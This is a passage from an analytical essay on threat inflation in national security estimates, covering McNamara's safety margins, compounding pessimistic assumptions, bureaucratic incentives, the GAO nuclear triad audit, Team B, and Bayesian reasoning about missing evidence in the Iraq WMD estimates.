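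He then described the force this rule had produced. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. If 400 of those reached the Soviet Union, they would be enough to destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. Some of the other 1,800 were needed because weapons would be lost in a surprise attack, fail in flight or be stopped by Soviet defences. Still, the alert force was more than five times the number that had to get through.

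McNamara had been blunter in private. In December 1962, according to the transcript that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, he advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement "and double it and buy it". In the table's terms, that is preparing for 200 when the median is 100. With a standard deviation of 50, doubling would make sense to someone who thought a missing unit was about 43 times as bad as a surplus one. With a standard deviation of 10, no plausible ratio would justify it.

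In the same 1967 speech that recommended planning for the worst plausible case, Robert McNamara warned that a nuclear build-up by either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", a consequence he had left out in 1962. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and blamed it for fuelling the arms race. His main example was missile defence. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' summary of the transcript, he said that if the United States built a heavy system across the whole country, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out.

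Gwertzman (1967) reported the next day, in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, that the heavy system would have cost about $40 billion. McNamara said that it would not bring "a significant improvement in our security". In an earlier private discussion, he had predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion and leave neither better off. In June 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2021), he spoke of the "insane road" that both countries were following. At a summit in New Jersey that month, he made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who apparently answered that there was nothing provocative about defending one's country against missiles.

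McNamara nevertheless announced in the speech a $5 billion "thin" missile defence against China, which American officials expected to have between 10 and 50 crude long-range missiles by the mid-1970s. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that it could cut American deaths in a Chinese attack from 5–10 million to under a million. McNamara admitted there would be strong pressure to expand it into a defence against the Soviet Union, and Senator William Fulbright predicted that it would "be thick before long". Time reported that critics attacked the plan for doing both too little and too much.

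The two halves of McNamara's position conflict. If each side prepares for the worst plausible case and also responds to the other's preparations, each side's safety margin becomes part of the threat the other must plan for. Suppose the rival in the table adds half a unit for every unit the ministry prepares for beyond 100. To keep its 90% assurance, the ministry must double its margin, from 13 to 26 with good information or from 64 to 128 with poor information. Both sides have then spent more, and the ministry is as likely to fall short as before. If the rival adds a full unit for every unit, no margin can give the ministry 90% assurance.

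### Margins on top of margins

A force planner can add a safety factor to calculations that are already pessimistic. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) described, with some sarcasm, how planners usually size a deterrent force. They work out how many weapons must reach their targets, allow for duds and misses, estimate how many missiles and aircraft would survive an attack "under the worst of circumstances", and then add a safety factor.

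McNamara's planners sometimes hedged openly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a survey of his statements, describes early calculations that used both the high and low ends of the intelligence estimates. In November 1965, McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, planned for a Soviet threat greater than any in the national estimates, though he told the president he thought it unlikely. The budget for the following year sped up work on a new submarine missile and paid for Minuteman III, a land-based missile with several independently aimed warheads, both as a hedge against a "higher-than-expected" threat.

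The formula shows how far a plan can overshoot when a planner adds a margin to an estimate that an analyst has already padded. Suppose an analyst with poor information believes the rival's most likely strength is 100 but reports 164, the 90th percentile, as the best estimate. The planner treats 164 as the median, applies the same 9 to 1 ratio and adds another 64, so the ministry prepares for 228. By the analyst's own estimate, the chance that the rival exceeds 228 is about one in 190. The plan would therefore suit someone who thought a missing unit was roughly 190 times as costly as a surplus one, which neither the analyst nor the planner believes.

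A margin protects against uncertainty analysts know about, but it may not be enough if their central assumption is wrong, as the low missile forecasts of the 1960s showed.

Margins also accumulate within a single estimate. The Air Force's bomber forecast, for example, combined several assumptions about Soviet factories. Suppose an estimate multiplies five such factors, which are independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale. A cautious analyst sets each at its 90th percentile, expecting the result to be a 90th-percentile estimate too.

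If an estimate multiplies five factors, each set at its 90th percentile, the result is far above the 90th percentile for the product. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the factors means adding them, so the five margins add up to five times the margin on one factor. The standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of one factor, because some factors will probably be lower than expected when others are higher. A 90th-percentile figure is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the product is 1.28 × 5/2.24, or about 2.87, standard deviations above its own median. That is roughly the 99.8th percentile, which the rival has about one chance in 480 of exceeding.

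If each of five factors has a 90th percentile 1.5 times its median, multiplying the five 90th percentiles gives an estimate 7.6 times the median of the product. The product's true 90th percentile is 2.5 times its median. A reviewer who checked the five assumptions separately would find each of them reasonable.

The calculation assumes the factors are independent, and sometimes they are not. A government that had ordered a crash programme would probably add shifts and open a second factory at the same time. If all five factors always rose and fell together, setting each at its 90th percentile would give the 90th percentile of the product, as the analyst intended. Real estimates fall between full independence and this case, so an analyst who combines several cautious assumptions needs to explain how they are connected.

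### What overestimates cost

The original argument includes only one cost of guessing too high, wasted money, which can be large. Money spent on an overestimated threat is also unavailable for other dangers, such as the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia that American estimators failed to foresee during the missile gap. Paul Warnke, who later led American arms-control negotiations under President Carter, thought that overspending could also make the country less secure, because the Soviet Union would respond in a comparable way.

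Multiple warheads are an instructive example of such a response. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, described their origins in The New York Review of Books in 1979. In the early 1960s, American officials saw construction near Leningrad and feared it was a huge missile defence. The site was apparently for shooting down aircraft, and the Soviet Union later abandoned it. The officials then worried about a missile defence around Moscow and a network of installations known as the Tallinn system. The CIA gradually concluded that the Tallinn system was also a defence against aircraft, but most of the Pentagon disagreed.

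These fears became one of the main justifications for putting several independently aimed warheads on each American missile, so that enough would get through. Development began in 1964, and the first such missiles entered service in June 1970. By then, work on the Moscow defence had slowed, and the vast Soviet missile defence the Pentagon had feared was never built. But one missile with several warheads could destroy several enemy silos, which gave each side more reason to fear a surprise attack. When the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles, Americans began to worry about the survival of Minuteman. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* lists this growing sense of vulnerability among the causes of the two countries' return to confrontation in the late 1970s.

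Kistiakowsky was arguing for an arms-control treaty when he wrote this, and he did not claim that fear of Soviet defences was the only reason for the new warheads. Moscow also encouraged the fear, as when Khrushchev boasted in 1961 of an interceptor that could "hit a fly in outer space". Even so, it is hard to describe the episode as harmless excess caution, because the warheads remained after the threat that had justified them was gone, and they helped to create a new threat.

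Overestimating Soviet capability may also have prevented an arms agreement. In the autumn of 1969, when it was not yet clear that either side had a working multiple-warhead system, one American agency proposed seeking a moratorium on tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly rejected the proposal. Senior officials were saying at the time that a new Soviet missile carried independently aimed warheads, although its three warheads could not be aimed separately. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a moratorium, but the false report made one seem less worth proposing.

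An overestimate can also help to start a war. The belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was central to the public case for the 2003 invasion, which killed thousands of Americans and many more Iraqis. It is less certain how far the belief caused the war, because the Bush administration may already have chosen war, in which case the estimate mainly helped to sell it. Either way, leaning toward a high estimate was dangerous for this decision. Soviet leaders had to consider the same danger as the possible target. According to Garthoff, the American estimate of February 1960 judged that they wanted a missile force large enough to deter and, if necessary, strike first, but thought they had to avoid provoking a preventive American attack.

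Repeated exaggeration makes later warnings less believable. A minister who knows that his analysts always pad their figures will start to subtract the padding, and will then underestimate the rival if they report an unpadded figure. Kistiakowsky's article discounts warnings in this way, citing twenty years of false alarms as a reason to doubt those of 1979. He was largely right, because the agencies were then overestimating Soviet modernisation, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a true warning. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some European officials doubted American intelligence of the coming attack partly because they remembered Iraq.

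Most of these costs depend on how the rival responds, and the rival may also be inflating its own estimates. Garthoff reports that the limited evidence available suggests Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western aggressiveness and capabilities. Each side's estimates always assumed that the other would start the war.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of American nuclear programmes dispute how much rivals react. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, accept that the superpowers paid attention to each other's forces but deny that the United States led the race. They report finding no evidence that American restraint produced Soviet restraint. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official whom they interviewed, pointed out that Moscow did not follow when the United States removed multiple warheads from its land-based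 missiles. They also quote Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". A related paper from the National Institute for Public Policy objects that the action-reaction theory treats other governments as unable to decide for themselves what their security requires.

If they are right, an overestimate does less harm than McNamara feared, since the rival would have built its weapons anyway. The best evidence they cite is a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which attributed the growth in Soviet numbers mainly to a vast defence industry that needed to keep its factories working. But it also found that the Soviet Union did respond to "qualitative technological advances" on the American side. Multiple warheads were one such advance. Much of the other evidence in their introduction comes from interviews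 with former officials, some of whom had run the programmes in question.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote the Pentagon's official history of the arms competition, which rejects simple theories on both sides. It found "complex patterns of mutual influence" but no general law of action and reaction. The size of the response to an overestimate therefore has to be judged case by case. It was probably small for the total number of Soviet missiles and larger for certain new technologies.

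Wohlstetter objected on economic grounds. He criticized a 1958 National Planning Association study that imagined the Soviet Union needing 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then building half a million missiles to destroy those. He calculated that the half million would have cost more than the American national product at the prices of the time. Any government would stop long before that because it has other uses for the money. In the second of his 1974 articles, Wohlstetter wrote that the supposed iron law of reaction was "made of plastic". He also noted that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since its peak of 1956–61.

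This is a good answer to the prediction of an endless spiral, but a weaker defence of overestimating, because a reaction that stops after one or two rounds can still leave both sides worse off. Wohlstetter also points out that a very large threat can make a response look futile. An exaggerated estimate could therefore persuade a government to give up on a useful defence, which makes overestimating an unreliable precaution.

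### Keeping the margin out of the estimate

The formula supports Garthoff's view that policymakers should choose the margin, because the right margin depends on the decision. Suppose the median estimate of a rival's strength is again 100, with a standard deviation of 50, and three officials read it. The first is planning shelters and thinks a shortfall would be nine times as harmful as an excess, so she should use 164. The second is negotiating an arms treaty and should use 100, because errors in either direction seem equally harmful. The third is considering a preventive attack and thinks a needless war would be three times as bad as a missed chance to stop the threat, so he should use 66. An analyst who reports only 164 helps the shelter planner but gives the third official a reason to attack that the evidence doesn't support.

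An analyst can serve all three officials by reporting a median together with the probability of higher and lower figures. Each official can then add or subtract a margin to suit the decision, and elected leaders, who answer to the public for the risks they take, remain responsible for the choice. Intelligence officers are experts on the rival's forces, but this gives them no special authority on how much money a country should spend to reduce a one-in-ten risk.

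There are practical reasons to build some of the safety margin into the estimate itself. A busy minister may remember the central figure and forget the range, and an officer whose job is to warn may reasonably fear that a danger described as unlikely will be ignored. Careful labels also don't stop officials from overstating the threat. Kistiakowsky recalled that the national estimates did separate the probable case from the worst case, but pessimistic officials treated the worst case as probable anyway. Still, when the cases are labelled, a sceptical colleague or a legislator with access to the document can see that a minister has quoted the 90th percentile as if it were the median, whereas if the analyst has already merged the two, even the minister cannot tell.

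## Services, contractors and politicians who gain from a larger threat

People may inflate an estimate out of self-interest as well as prudence. The air force that estimates a rival's missiles may want more missiles of its own, and the senator who repeats the estimate may represent the town that would build them. In his Cato Institute chapter, Friedman argues that nations misjudge threats mainly because leaders deliberately mislead the public. He explains the leaders' behaviour by looking at who gains from a larger threat and who pays for it.

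### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Friedman builds on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a country of 100 million households spends $10 billion on a bomber it doesn't need because of an exaggerated threat. Each household loses $100, which is too little to make anyone study foreign air defences or organise a protest. The air force, the manufacturer and the factory towns stand to share $10 billion, so they have good reason to hire experts and lobby for years.

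The same logic applies to farm subsidies, but Friedman thinks defence is especially prone to it because the facts are hard to check. Few people outside government can find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles, so most public information about threats comes from officials or from analysts with ties to them.

His theory also predicts that people will resist exaggeration when the response to a threat places a heavy burden on them in particular, because they then have a reason to examine the claim. Young Americans facing the draft for Vietnam had such a reason. The theory also predicts that fears will outlast dangers, because an organisation that grew to meet a threat will still need a budget when the threat fades.

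### How an interest reaches an estimate

A military service has the most direct influence on an estimate, since its own intelligence branch contributes to it. According to Friedman, services promote the threats that suit the way they already fight. An air force built around long-range bombing will stress enemy bombers and missiles, and may show little interest in guerrillas. Its officers don't have to lie, because the service trains them to believe in its mission and promotes those who serve it well. The CIA should be more accurate, since accuracy is its job, but it may move towards the services' view to avoid being isolated.

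Contractors rarely make detailed claims about foreign weapons, because their interest is obvious. Instead they lobby, give money to campaigns and pay for studies by nominally independent analysts. Friedman thinks local jobs influence legislators far more than donations do. A firm that spreads its factories and subcontracts across the country gives many members of Congress a reason to defend claims about the threat that justifies the work, though members also seek those jobs unprompted. Members seldom question the threat behind a colleague's project. Reporters depend on officials for secret information, and tend to challenge a claim only when other officials dispute it. The trade press presumably has even less reason to be sceptical, since it also depends on the industry for news and advertising. Friedman argues mostly from theory here, and doesn't measure how much any of these influences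 raises threat estimates.

An opposition candidate can gain by accusing the government of neglecting a threat. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and President Eisenhower could not rebut him with satellite photographs without revealing the satellites. Within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. Kennedy may well have believed what he said in the campaign, because the secret estimates of 1960 also forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles.

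Officials with access to secrets can mislead by choosing which ones to release. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives examples from the months before the Iraq war. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the Bush administration published part of the new intelligence estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret until the following July. It also quoted Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he defected in 1995, as evidence that Iraq had lied to inspectors. It did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war.

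### The missile-gap dissents

The missile gap can be used to test the argument that agencies' interests shape their estimates, because agencies with different interests estimated the same Soviet force. The highest and lowest estimates fit this argument well. The Air Force, which wanted a large missile force, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which stood to lose money to that force, gave the lowest.

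Interest explains the middle of the ranking less well. According to Garthoff, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Joint Staff's gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's, and the CIA's were in the upper middle, yet the State Department had no missiles to buy. The causes he stresses, poor information and a preference for high guesses, could have affected any agency. In February 1960 the Army and Navy's forecast for mid-1963 was wrong by nearly half as much as the Air Force's. By August they had cut their figure and the Air Force had raised its own, so their error was less than a fifth of the Air Force's. Interest better explains this later divergence than the original mistake. Garthoff also blames poor analysis of the available information only in the case of the Air Force's position.

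It is less clear that the Army and Navy gained by estimating low. The Army was developing a missile defence, Nike-Zeus, and the Navy was building submarines whose missiles would be hard for the Soviet Union to find and destroy. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for both, so critics could also have blamed self-interest if the two services had estimated high.

The Air Force's figures may also have been sincere. Officers who had spent their careers preparing for long-range nuclear attack could easily have assumed that Soviet planners wanted as many missiles as possible. Their service's interests may have helped form that belief, but that would not mean they reported numbers they thought were false. Private Air Force papers with lower figures than its official dissents would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than the ranking is.

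Each service's record in its own field is also mixed. According to Garthoff, the military intelligence services introduced most of the errors in the force estimates of the 1950s. Several suited the service concerned, such as forecasts of too many Soviet submarines and of a Soviet aircraft carrier force. But low estimates of Soviet manpower in the early 1950s did not suit the US Army, which could have used higher ones to argue for more divisions, and low forecasts of medium bombers did not suit the Air Force.

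Rivalry between services may have exposed the Air Force's figures to criticism. Friedman thinks this check has since weakened. Each service's share of the defence budget has stayed roughly constant since the Kennedy administration, so all of them gain more from enlarging the total than from attacking one another's claims.

### The audit of the nuclear triad

A later review covered a much wider set of claims. In April 1990 a congressional committee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, to evaluate plans for modernising the American nuclear "triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The auditors used about 250 technical reports and more than 200 interviews. Eleanor Chelimsky, the GAO official responsible for the study, reported in *Unclassified Summary Statement on the GAO Triad Project* (1992) that they had found "systematic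 disparities" between official claims and the data.

The Pentagon had overstated the Soviet threat to all three parts of the triad:

- **Bombers.** Officials had justified the B-2 stealth bomber partly by forecasting much stronger Soviet air defences. Data for 1972–1991 showed that the Soviet Union never deployed them.
- **Land-based missiles.** Claims that a Soviet attack could destroy American missiles in their silos used the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive yield and reliability all at once. They also ignored the submarines and bombers that would have retaliated.
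- **Submarines.** Officials warned of future breakthroughs in detecting submarines, for which the auditors found no support. They often cited this danger to the Navy's submarines as a reason to buy new bombers and land-based missiles.

The Pentagon replied that old projections always differ from later ones. Chelimsky (1993) answered in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* that such errors normally include both overestimates and underestimates, but that the Pentagon had "rarely if ever" understated the threat.

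One-sided errors could still come from honest caution. The auditors also checked the Pentagon's claims about its own weapons, and those findings help to separate caution from self-interest. The table compares the auditors' findings with the errors expected from a cautious planner and from someone who wanted to buy new weapons.

| Subject of the claim | Cautious planner | Buyer of new weapons | GAO finding |
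|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet threat | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Performance of existing weapons | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Performance of proposed weapons | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Cost of proposed weapons | Too high | Too low | Too low |

The Pentagon's errors in all four rows favoured buying new weapons. A planner who feared being caught short would instead have doubted that new weapons would work as promised and allowed for higher costs. This pattern is better evidence for the interest argument than the missile-gap ranking is, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since people who develop new weapons can be sincerely too optimistic about them.

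In at least one case the auditors did find deception. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994), the record of a June 1993 hearing, includes Chelimsky's testimony that her team had received false data on how visible the B-1B bomber was to radar. The team found out because somebody had accidentally sent it a memo listing both the figures meant for the GAO and the real ones. The false data concerned an American aircraft, however, not a Soviet threat.

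At the same hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, called the study excellent and said he agreed with most of it. He accepted that Soviet air defences had grown less than forecast, but thought they were still dangerous enough to justify stealth. Iraq had used older versions of the same equipment in 1991, and American stealth fighters had attacked Baghdad without losing an aircraft. An inflated forecast can therefore support a weapon that is worth having for other reasons.

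The study is limited as evidence about estimates in general because it covered nuclear programmes from a period when estimates of Soviet modernisation were mostly too high. An audit of the 1960s would probably have found threats understated too. Chelimsky testified that the shortfall in air defences was visible well before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the collapse of the Soviet Union doesn't explain the result. Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO report on the nuclear triad*, agreed that officials had vastly overstated the triad's vulnerability, but he had worked for the committee that held the hearing, so this is not an independent check.

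### Why open debate may not correct the claims

In a democracy, opposition politicians, reporters and outside experts should be able to expose an exaggerated threat. Political scientists call this the marketplace of ideas. Voters bear the burdens of war, so they should reject weak arguments for it once they have heard the other side. Kaufmann gives five reasons why this did not happen before the Iraq war.

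Before 2002, the debate over Iraq was mainly about whether the United States could stop it from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The Bush administration changed the main question to whether Saddam Hussein might attack Americans, possibly through terrorists, and this split the people who had supported containment. Kaufmann compares the change to American politics in the 1850s, when the Republicans gained power by shifting the main issue from economics, on which the Democrats usually won, to slavery, which divided them.

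The president also controlled the secret intelligence, and the public gave his claims more weight than those of independent critics. The institutions that should have challenged him were weak. Many Democrats feared looking soft on security. Kaufmann cites the media-criticism group FAIR, which counted 393 sources quoted in television news stories about Iraq over two weeks in early 2003. More than half were American officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed scepticism. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made people more willing to believe in new dangers.

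All of these except the last are lasting features of American politics, so Kaufmann expects the marketplace could fail again, but he says one case cannot show how often. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, adds early estimates of the Soviet threat and the escalation in Vietnam. But these are also instances of threat inflation, so they can't show how often debate stops it. Scholars also dispute Kaufmann's explanation of the Iraq case. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, offer competing accounts, and *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor fear after the 2001 attacks explains what happened.

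The missile gap complicates Kaufmann's argument about presidential authority. Eisenhower had great prestige as a former general and access to all the intelligence, yet he failed to persuade the country that it was safe. These advantages may help a president more in raising an alarm than in calming one, especially when the reassuring evidence is secret.

### Reasons to understate a threat

Politicians can also gain from a smaller threat. Friedman notes that presidents may play down dangers when they want to cut military spending, end a war, or move money from an old threat to a new one. A president who wants to start a war has reason to exaggerate the enemy's threat but minimise the risks of fighting. According to Kaufmann, the administration did both in 2002–03, exaggerating Iraq's weapons and arguing that the occupation would be short and cheap. At the 1993 hearing, Senator William Cohen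 warned that a new administration might distort data to justify budget cuts, as earlier ones had been accused of doing to justify purchases.

A service's interest can also change with the weapon under discussion. An air force that wants a new bomber gains by saying that enemy defences will defeat the old one, but it gains by saying the opposite if it has to defend the old bomber against cancellation.

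The best-known charge of deliberate understatement came from the Team B panel. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), said that the analysts who drafted the national estimates sometimes seemed inclined to minimise the Soviet build-up. It suggested that they worried about the effect on détente (the easing of relations with Moscow), arms-control talks, opinion in Congress and "certain U. S. forces". Some panel members also thought that civilian agencies toned down the military's warnings out of bureaucratic rivalry.

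Team B conceded that none of the judgments was "demonstrably directed", and attributed them mainly to the analysts' awareness of the policies at stake. Its argument therefore has the same weakness as the case against the Air Force in the missile gap, because it shows that people had a motive but not that they acted on it. The low missile forecasts of the 1960s are consistent with the charge. The forecasts made from 1974 onwards fit it less well, because they were too high, and if the charge were right, détente and arms-control talks should have pulled them down.

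## Errors of reasoning that enlarge a threat

Even an analyst with no budget to defend can overestimate a rival by reasoning badly from the evidence. Some of the most damaging mistakes begin when analysts search for a weapon and find no evidence of it.

### Team B on submarine detection

The United States relied on missile submarines because the Soviet Union could not find them at sea. By the early 1970s American agencies knew that Soviet scientists were working hard to find them, partly through non-acoustic detection, which means methods that do not rely on sound. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, gives examples such as sensing a submarine's magnetic effect or using lasers to spot the disturbance it makes at the surface. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union had "little potential" for detecting and tracking the submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years.

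Team B, the outside panel of 1976, attacked this judgment with an argument that ran roughly as follows:

1. Soviet leaders gave the destruction of missile submarines one of their highest priorities, and had worked on the problem since the late 1950s.
2. They were behind in acoustic detection, so in the mid-1960s they made a major commitment to other methods.
3. Their spending on this research had grown for ten years, and Americans did not fully understand the technologies.
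4. Therefore "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand".
5. Perhaps, then, the Soviet Union had already deployed some non-acoustic systems and would soon deploy more.
6. It was therefore illogical to forecast ten years without success.

The absence of a system is hard to understand only on the assumption that so much effort should have produced one. The panel passed over the simplest explanation, that finding a submarine in an ocean is extremely difficult and the research had not worked. Its example of a technical breakthrough was an airborne magnetic detector with a range of a mile or more, which Americans had already built. Even a detector with that range would search only a narrow strip of sea.

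The panel had reason to complain, because the agencies made a firm ten-year forecast while admitting to serious gaps in their knowledge of Soviet research. The panel also hedged its suggestion with "could be" and asked for a neutral scientific review. But it claimed that the agencies had put the chance of Soviet success at zero, when they had written "little potential".

### Bayes' rule and missing evidence

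Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, shows how much an analyst can learn from finding nothing. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a system exists. Let m be the chance of seeing nothing if it does exist, and n the chance of seeing nothing if it does not. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the system exists is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × n)

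Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability, p, that a rival has a system. She sets n, the probability that a search finds nothing if the system doesn't exist, at 98%, because a false report or stray signal will look like a system one time in fifty. If the search would miss a real system half the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 11%. If it would miss a real system 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate only to about 19.5%. The table also includes a colleague who starts at 80%.

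| Chance of missing a real system | Analyst who starts at 20% | Analyst who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 67.1% |
| 95% | 19.5% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 20.3% | 80.3% |

When the search is poor, finding nothing barely changes either analyst's estimate, so it cannot settle their disagreement. Soviet spending and priorities were reasons for Team B to start with a higher probability, but not to raise it again when no system appeared.

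Evidence from repeated searches can add up, though slowly. Suppose analysts start with a 20% estimate that a system exists and search once a year, with an independent 95% chance of missing a real system each time. Ten years without a sighting lower the estimate to about 15.5%, and thirty years lower it to 9%. But if they miss the system every year for the same reason, for example because nobody knows what signal to look for, they learn little in the tenth year that they did not learn in the first.

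Finding nothing raises the probability that a system exists only if an empty search is more likely when the system exists than when it doesn't. Deliberate concealment can have this effect if it also removes innocent signs that analysts would otherwise expect to see. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. If such a silence had a 90% chance of occurring with a secret project and a 10% chance without one, it would raise the probability of a project from 20% to 69%. Team B could not argue this way, because there was no such silence about Soviet research on submarine detection. The panel itself cited substantial intelligence about it.

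### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

American agencies overestimated Iraq in 2002 partly because they had underestimated it before. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, traces the error to November 1990. At that time, the agencies thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

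That surprise influenced their judgments for years. In October 1997 they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, and estimated that it would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb. But six years had passed since the war, and they could not be sure whether those five to seven years had already begun.

By October 2002 most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons and up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stockpile of biological weapons and no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

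The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to start by suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, but objected that analysts then demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts who expect perfect concealment assume a 100% chance that a search will miss any weapons that exist, so under Bayes' rule a search that finds nothing cannot lower their estimate. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Intelligence Committee had also concluded that a presumption of concealment skewed the assessments.

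Some analysts treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which most US intelligence agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and the tubes matched the dimensions and material of rocket tubes it had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts called this explanation a "cover story". Iraq would have given the same explanation whether it was making rockets or hiding a nuclear programme, so the explanation alone proved nothing. However, the matching dimensions should have counted in favour of rockets.

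Even Iraqi attempts to cooperate could look suspicious. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes an intercepted order to remove mentions of "nerve agents". Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the order to the United Nations in February 2003 as proof of obstruction, but a later Pentagon study concluded that he and the intelligence agencies had misread it.

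Analysts also failed to account for how their evidence was collected. The number of satellite images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how much coverage had increased. They saw more activity and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but they may have seen more only because the sites were photographed more often. Partly on this basis, they estimated that Iraq had added to its chemical stockpile within the past year.

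The WMD Commission uses "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The figure of 500 tons rested largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts, and few readers of the estimate could have known this. One senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left of its chemical programme. Then a source code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons facilities in reports he had made up, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

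Old chemical weapons decay. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* (2004) suggested that analysts had failed to track this decay and had assumed that anything Iraq could not prove it had destroyed was still active. Rolf Ekeus, who led the United Nations inspectors from 1991 to 1997, said that the large stocks of nerve agent they found had lost most of their lethality by 1991. The State Department's intelligence bureau avoided the main nuclear error. According to *WMD in Iraq*, it found the evidence inadequate and would not predict when Iraq might complete "activities it does not now see happening".

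Critics doubt that these were all innocent mistakes. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, but Cirincione (2005) points to a passage deep in its report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" when they questioned Curveball's reliability. A critic in The New York Review of Books argues that the administration got the frightening estimate it needed to persuade Congress. Analysts may not notice or admit to pressure, so their denials do not rule it out. Still, other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons, which suggests that errors of reasoning account for much of the failure.

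Wolf argues in *Looking Backward and Forward* that an estimate of high probability can be sound even if nobody finds the weapons. He is right about the logic, but the commission also faulted how the analysts reached their conclusion and how little they told policymakers about the weakness of the evidence.

### Inferring capability from intention

In its argument about submarines, Team B inferred what Soviet leaders might already have from what they wanted. The analysts who predicted a bomber gap had reasoned similarly when they assumed that Moscow "required" a large intercontinental force, as did those who later took a site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for a beam-weapon facility.

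Analysts can most safely infer what a rival has from what it wants when the rival already knows how to make the weapon. Once the Soviet Union had a practical intercontinental missile, the size of its force depended mainly on how much its leaders chose to spend. But a way of finding submarines across a whole ocean depended on scientific discoveries that no leader could order, so analysts could infer little about whether the Soviet Union had one from how much it wanted one.

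The reasoning can also become circular. Garthoff describes a tendency in the late 1970s and early 1980s to infer offensive intentions from the growth of Soviet forces. If analysts also forecast large forces because they believe the rival's intentions are offensive, each belief seems to confirm the other, even though the analysts have no new evidence for either.

### Mirror-imaging

When analysts lack evidence about a rival's aims, they may resort to mirror-imaging, assuming that the rival thinks and plans as their own side would. The Team B panel called this perhaps the gravest cause of error in the national estimates. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the panel thought the estimators had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. If the panel was right, mirror-imaging had made the Soviet Union look less dangerous than it was.

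Assuming that a rival's forces will operate like one's own can also make the rival look more dangerous. In 1954 American estimators forecast 850 Soviet tanker aircraft, although Garthoff notes that the Soviet Air Force then had no experience of refuelling in flight. American bombers depended on tankers, so the estimators may have assumed that Soviet ones would too.

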